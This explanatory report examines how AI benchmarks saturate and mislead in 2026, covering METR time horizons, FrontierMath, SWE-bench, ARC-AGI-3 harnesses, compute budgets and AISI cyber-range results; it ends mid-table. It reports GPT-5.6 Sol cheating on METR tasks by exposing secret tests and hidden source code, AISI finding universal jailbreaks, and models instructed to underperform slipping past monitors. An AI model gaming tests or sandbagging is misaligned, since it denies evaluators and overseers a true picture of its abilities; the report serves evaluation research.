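A test can rank two models only if it includes tasks that the stronger one solves and the weaker one usually fails. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the test is saturated and no longer separates them. Its scores then don't show how far the leader's ability extends, and a follower that also scores near the maximum looks closer to the leader than it is. In 2026 this happened to one of the best-known charts of AI progress, a set of research-level mathematics problems and a standard test of programming skill.

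### How METR builds a time horizon

The chart comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The model tends to work several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run unattended.

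METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the model, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. METR then sets the model up with a harness, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. A program can score all of the roughly 1,000 runs. With restarts and checks for cheating, the work takes at least one to two weeks.

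The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of completing it is

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. This doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

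The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

### Above sixteen hours

That 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. The results therefore gave a fairly good lower limit and a very poor upper one.

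In May METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lengths of many long tasks were also uncertain. When it relaunched the suite in January, METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

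With so little evidence at the top, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos had outgrown the suite only at the arbitrary 50 per cent standard, and that plenty of headroom remains at 80 or 95 per cent. He has a point, since the 80 per cent horizon for Mythos was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the suite has many more tasks around that length. The 80 per cent horizon is probably the right measure for an employer who needs reliable work, but an attacker who can keep trying may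 be content with a 20 per cent success rate. A curve through 80 per cent at 4 hours and 50 per cent at 16 hours reaches 20 per cent at 64 hours, and METR had almost no tasks of that length to check it against.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June by cheating. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

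| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years. Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them removes the results for several of the long tasks METR most needs.

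METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that was based on confidential information.

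### What the time horizons still show

METR's estimate of the pace of progress is more reliable than its estimates of the level. On 29 November a pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the check could not rule out.

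Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Saying that one country's models have ten times the horizon of another's means little without giving both horizons.

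The chart is of limited use for that comparison anyway, because METR has rarely tested recent Chinese models. Its update log lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, then only American models up to May 2026. METR says its capacity is limited and its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. To test an open-weight model, it must also find a company that will run the model reliably without keeping a copy of METR's private tasks.

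METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

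Those results suggest that the only difficult tasks running out are those that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin had already objected that METR's tasks were unrealistic, partly because a program had to be able to score them, and that METR had timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

Companies have many realistic tasks in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is 80 per cent. Naam calculates horizons of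 about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

METR has said for some time that the charts measure a different kind of work, which seems more accurate than Naam's conclusion that they are wrong. METR's tasks are tidy and suit someone new to a project, whereas a company's own engineers know the code and do the same work faster. So the charts can overstate how much a model contributes in an office and, at their upper end, understate what it can do on well-specified problems. Breaking into a computer system is closer to a well-specified problem, because a program can check whether the attack worked. Governments also can't use OpenAI's figures to compare countries, since nobody outside the company can give the same tasks to a Chinese model.

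### FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

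The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, leaving them out would have raised the launch score only from 5 to about 9 per cent.

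Errors in the answer key hardly affect the score of a model that fails most problems, but they can stop a very strong model from scoring above 80 or 90 per cent. Even without errors, 43 problems are too few to measure such a model precisely. If it solves all of them, its true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 93 to 100 per cent.

Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model passes a problem if its fix satisfies automatic tests. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark as a measure of frontier coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI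 has since also withdrawn support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

The audit found faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it covered, which is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. It covered only problems that models found hard, so it does not show that most of the set is faulty. Even so, a model that wrote a correct repair every time, without having seen the tests, might score as little as 84 per cent. As models improve, they solve most of the sound problems, and faulty ones make up a growing share of their remaining failures.

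### How saturation hides a national gap

CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4, but on an easy test this gap makes little difference to their scores. If the weaker model scores 95 per cent, its odds are 19 to 1, so the stronger model's are about 268 to 1, which is a score of 99.6 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for harder tests, treating every task in a test as equally difficult.

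| Weaker model | Stronger model | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 21% | 79% | 58 points |
| 5% | 43% | 38 points |

The two models are equally far apart in ability in every row, but the gap between their scores ranges from about 5 to 58 points. It is widest when the tasks' difficulty is midway between the two models' abilities. A test can also be too hard to show much difference. If the weaker model solved one task in a thousand, the stronger one would solve about 14, and both would score below 2%.

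CAISI's results roughly fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 0 to 3 points on the three mathematics contests, where both models scored at least 96 per cent, and by 34 and 33 points on the two held-out tests, where DeepSeek scored 44 and 46 per cent. But saturation does not explain everything. Both models scored 96 per cent on one of the contests, where a 14-fold advantage should have put GPT-5.5 at 99.7. Either that contest has some flawed questions or DeepSeek V4 is about as good as GPT-5.5 at contest mathematics.

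A few flawed questions can make the gap between two models look much smaller. If 2 per cent of the tasks in the table's first row had wrong answer keys, the two scores would drop to 93.1 and 97.6 per cent, and the stronger model's odds of success would appear three times as high instead of fourteen. SWE-bench Verified may have had the same effect on a larger scale. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 81 per cent and DeepSeek V4 at 74, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 1.5 times as high. If the highest achievable score is 84 per cent, GPT-5.5 missed only 3 points and DeepSeek missed 10, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 3.6 times as high.

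In all these cases, the error makes the following country look closer to the leader than it is. A government in the leading country that relied on saturated tests would underestimate its lead, and one in the following country would think it had nearly caught up.

### Training on the test and training towards it

A model trains on a test when the questions and answers are in its training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. This can happen by accident, because public benchmarks appear in many places online. Developers train a model towards a test deliberately, by making or buying practice tasks that resemble the benchmark's. The model then gets better at that type of task without having seen the actual questions.

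Some of the skill a model gains by training towards a test carries over to real work. Interconnects uses "benchmaxxing" only when the focus on test sets makes real performance differ meaningfully from the published scores. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price and help it raise money.

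Interconnects points out that Chinese developers can keep raising their models' benchmark scores while American companies do pre-release testing. They may also be buying many of the same practice environments as their American rivals, from the same American data companies.

Suppose this extra practice multiplies a follower's odds of success on public benchmarks by five and leaves its other abilities unchanged. A fourteenfold gap in odds would then look less than threefold on those benchmarks. The size of the real effect is unknown, and American companies practise for benchmarks too, so nobody can simply correct for it. Held-out tests limit the problem, but a developer can still practise on similar tasks.

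### Replacing the tests

Epoch's ECI and similar combined indices can avoid saturation because they don't depend on any single benchmark. When an old benchmark no longer separates the best models, Epoch can add a harder one and keep old and new models on one scale, provided that some models have taken both. The index has kept rising as individual tests have saturated. Both ECI and METR's chart show that progress sped up in 2024, though Epoch AI estimates the acceleration at 90 per cent on its own index and 40 per cent on METR's.

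People have used such indices to extend METR's chart. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the range METR could check, and it depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

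A combined index also becomes less certain at the top when hard tasks are scarce. In Epoch's data to December 2025, the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. The range extends almost twice as far upwards as downwards, and the next two models' ranges are also lopsided in that direction. This would be expected if the benchmarks contained too few tasks that these models failed. A combined index therefore still depends on people producing new tests.

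Long tasks are expensive to add to a test. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones. Suppose METR wanted three people to complete each of twenty month-long tasks (160 working hours each). That would take 9,600 hours of skilled work, nearly five years for one person, not counting failed attempts or the time to write the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach the length of the longest tasks in about eight months, even if those tasks are four times the current horizon.

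Even well-funded testers can misjudge how long a new test will stay too hard for models. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

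## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model

Even when models have not outgrown a test, their scores can vary widely depending on how the tester runs it. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model on the same set of puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower score left plenty of room for better models to improve on it, while the higher one meant the test was saturated.

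### The games

ARC-AGI-3 succeeds ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract puzzles that CAISI gave to DeepSeek V4. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small turn-based games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to work out both by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

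Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. On that basis, the foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, though a typical person would not finish them all.

The score also depends on efficiency. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

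When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent.

### What the second harness changed

OpenAI's staff found Sol's 7.8 per cent puzzling, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They traced much of the low score to the harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, and the official harness discarded it after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

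OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol then scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

Five weeks later, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on its 55 semi-private games, which it keeps for testing commercial models. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

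| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

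With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, probably because a model that retains its plan does not have to reconstruct it. The Standard scores are less orderly, and Astra did much better with reasoning turned off than at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain some of that difference.

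ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the comparable figure because other developers' models play under the same conditions, in which each model has to decide for itself what to write down. The 99.9 per cent score shows what a well-equipped user could achieve with Astra, since any developer can switch on the same features. OpenAI put the higher figure in its launch announcement, and many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web (TNW) did so too, and corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

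ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard and gave them a separate community one, because it had concluded that their scores largely measure the ingenuity of the engineers. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. But the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any game, so this objection does not apply to it. ARC Prize's remaining argument for the Standard harness is that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with only its own notes.

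OpenAI replies that its models learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning handicaps them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the point applies to any developer, because the same harness may still suit some models better than others.

The ranking of models may also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 5 trails Astra by 32 points on the Standard harness, but TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for the same model. These results are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own runs, because people who build a harness can study the public games first. If they hold up, most of Astra's lead over Opus 5 on this test comes from how well each model performs with a bare interface.

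### The other levers

Evaluators can change other things besides memory. The simplest is the prompt, and changing it moved GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent.

Tools usually come with better prompts. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute spent two weeks improving one model's instructions, command-line tool and harness structure for cyber tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new setup matched the old one's performance with about 13 per cent of the tokens, so a good harness can partly replace a large token budget. On a public programming benchmark, the best harnesses built by outsiders raised success rates by almost 40 per cent in late 2024. That advantage has since shrunk, and AISI is unsure whether newer models need less help or scores are nearing the benchmark's maximum.

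The computing budget for each task can matter even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' 80 per cent time horizon on these tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

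A sevenfold rise in the time horizon is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 2.5-million-token budget. With 50 million tokens, the recent trend is about 60 per cent steeper, which implies a doubling time of about three months. At these rates, the larger budget was equivalent to roughly 8 to 13 months of progress, at least as much as most estimates of the whole American lead over China.

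Scores on other kinds of task rise less. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from each change, in percentage points. The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
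|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two programming tests already had generous budgets, which helps explain why they gained so little from larger ones. HealthBench's budget was not generous, but making it 600 times as large still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

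Repeated attempts help most when the model finds out whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to someone who can't tell which answer is right, such as a patient given several conflicting ones, because the model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. A hacker can more or less tell, since each attempt either gets him into the computer or doesn't.

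Further training changes the weights themselves. In the 2025 ARC Prize competition on ARC-AGI-2, a team from Nvidia took first place with 24 per cent, using a model of only 4 billion weights. A trillion-weight model would be 250 times larger. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles and continued training it during the test. The result shows how well a small model can do with such training, but not how much the training added to its score.

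The last factor is whether safeguards are on. They limit what an ordinary customer can get from a model, but they probably do less to limit the most that anyone can get from it. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of requests. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Of two models released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak this way and the other took more than 7 hours.

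### Gains from outside the model

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues had already studied how far people can improve a finished model without repeating its expensive main training run. They found that specialised data could improve a model as much as multiplying the computing power of that run by 1,000, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that such gains now account for a growing share of progress. Of the three kinds they distinguish, inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools, harnesses and specialised further training. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and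 a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.

Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and the testers lack, such as a government's secret list of software flaws, its data on dangerous pathogens or a classified range for practising cyberattacks. Nobody outside that government can include these in a test, so a state may get more from a model than its developer measured. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the size of the gain very hard to estimate.

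One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit. On one game, BP35, for example, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without help. Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level testing remains relevant and want governments to add other kinds of oversight. They call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and say developers increasingly try to establish what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. An evaluator can approximate that by giving a skilled team the same money and time.

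### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test network once, the evaluator knows that it can. If it fails a hundred times in a row, the evaluator can be fairly confident that this model, with this harness and this budget, succeeds less than about 3 per cent of the time. The model might still succeed more often with a different harness. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness would have been wrong to conclude from Astra's score of 62.7 per cent that it could do no better. No finite series of tests can prove that a model has no further capability, because somebody may always find a better method of eliciting it.

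To judge how much a failure shows about a model's ability, AISI checks whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. If it is, the true figure is almost certainly higher. If the score levelled off long before then, more tokens probably won't help, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can also result from how the test manages the model's memory or limits its turns.

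A model that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, can score higher than its ability warrants, so its score may not be a true lower bound on what it can do. A genuine lower bound is often all a government needs, because once a model has shown that it can do something dangerous, the government can act without knowing how much more it can do. But officials who want to rule out a danger need more than a lower bound.

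A model might also do worse on purpose. AISI notes that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. It also reports that models told to underperform can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By late 2025 AISI had not found any model doing this without instructions. If one did, its score would understate its ability however large the budget, and the usual remedies for weak elicitation would not help.

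### Testing a foreign model

OpenAI's staff looked into Sol's low score because it clashed with what they had seen the model do elsewhere. An evaluator abroad has seen less of the model and is more likely to accept a low score. He may also not know which settings and prompts its developer trained it to work with. If the maker of an open-weight model does not offer it online, ARC Prize tests it through another company's service, which may lack features the maker built. Each of these problems can make a foreign model look weaker than it is.

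The problem is probably worse for China than for the United States. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them, remove the safeguards and train them further. Chinese testers mostly have to use American models through a commercial service, with the safeguards on and no access to the weights.

A fixed token budget can bias a comparison in the other direction. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tight cap tends to hold back the strongest model most. CAISI's fixed budget was fair, but if the American models would have made better use of a larger one, its comparison understates the American lead. There is no reason to expect this understatement to cancel out any handicap that the shared harness imposed on the Chinese models.

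Comparing models fairly and finding out everything a model can do therefore require different tests. An evaluator who wants to know whose models are better should hold the harness and the budget constant. A defence ministry that wants to know what a rival's best engineers could do with a model should use every available means of improving its performance, even if that makes the result useless for ranking. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3 and labels each one. Doing the same across many benchmarks would be expensive, since every Astra run in the table cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's own policy allows.

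Evaluators can partly answer the charge that they underrate foreign models by first reproducing the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 on GPQA-Diamond. A match rules out gross mistakes, but GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions that the model answers in one go. Sol could have passed a check like that and still lost its plans between moves in ARC-AGI-3. Reproducing a score on a long task with tools would be a much stronger check.

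The developer's figures are also an imperfect standard. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five results had changed after publication. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run. A developer's best score is also only a lower bound on the model's capability, since outsiders sometimes find a better harness.

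Companies that sell models have a reason to object when an outsider scores them too low, but a military laboratory that would rather have its rivals underestimate it does not. OpenAI publicly explained what was wrong with its ARC-AGI-3 result, and five weeks later ARC Prize was reporting scores from a second harness.

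## Claude Mythos Preview's cyber results: a jump ahead of the trend

Even a careful test can mislead a government if models improve faster than the testers expect. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations, had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. No model had done that before. AISI had estimated the pace of progress in cyber skills twice in the previous six months, and Mythos Preview exceeded both estimates.

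### The simulated attack

AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". It is the same 32-step, 20-hour attack that Kimi K3 attempted in July. It takes place on a cyber range, a practice network for attackers, with about 20 computers in four sections. The experts who built the range planted the weaknesses along the route. The model starts with some access to the network and tries to take control of all of it.

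Most of AISI's earlier cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, while the range also tests whether a model can keep a plan going through dozens of steps.

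OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it two completions in ten attempts. In May AISI raised that to three, and reported six for a newer version of Mythos Preview, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | AISI's report | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
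|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes one attempt in ten, on average, would still fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so Opus 4.6's zero completions do not prove that it was incapable of the attack. The rise from three completions to six could also be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never finished it. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely.

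A company's real network would usually be harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and little defensive software. Its designers also built in a way through, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that the test did not show whether it could beat good defences. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article, accepts that Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought a step-change but warns that synthetic tests give a limited understanding of real-world use. The token budget, however, limited the model's results. Each attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit.

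### Two forecasts in six months

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, using much the same method as METR but with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belongs, publicised that figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second.

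Then AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". AISI said it could not tell whether the results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, which was sensible caution with only two new models.

AISI knew its forecast had been too low, but it could not put a firm number on how far the models had exceeded the trends. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. As with METR's chart, there were no harder tasks to show where the models would start to fail.

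The February estimate of the doubling time had seemed fairly reliable. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's software results implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But leaving out one model at a time shows only that no single past model determines the trend, so it provides little evidence about how the next model will perform.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

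Researchers had been arguing about sudden jumps for several years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, which is why the finding worried people who study the risks of AI.

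In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer must match exactly, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, the same as a random guess. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

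Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because they saw jumps on classification tasks as well. Later work partly supported both views. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring rules. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training a model specifically on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could use this to predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

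Some jumps result from the scoring rule, others probably do not, and a tester can sometimes predict a jump. These studies mostly concerned short questions. The exact-match problem is more extreme for a long attack, because one failure at any step can spoil the whole attempt.

### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, the steps are independent, and an attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*³², and the average number of steps completed is *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*).

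| Chance per step | Average steps | Chance of a complete attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
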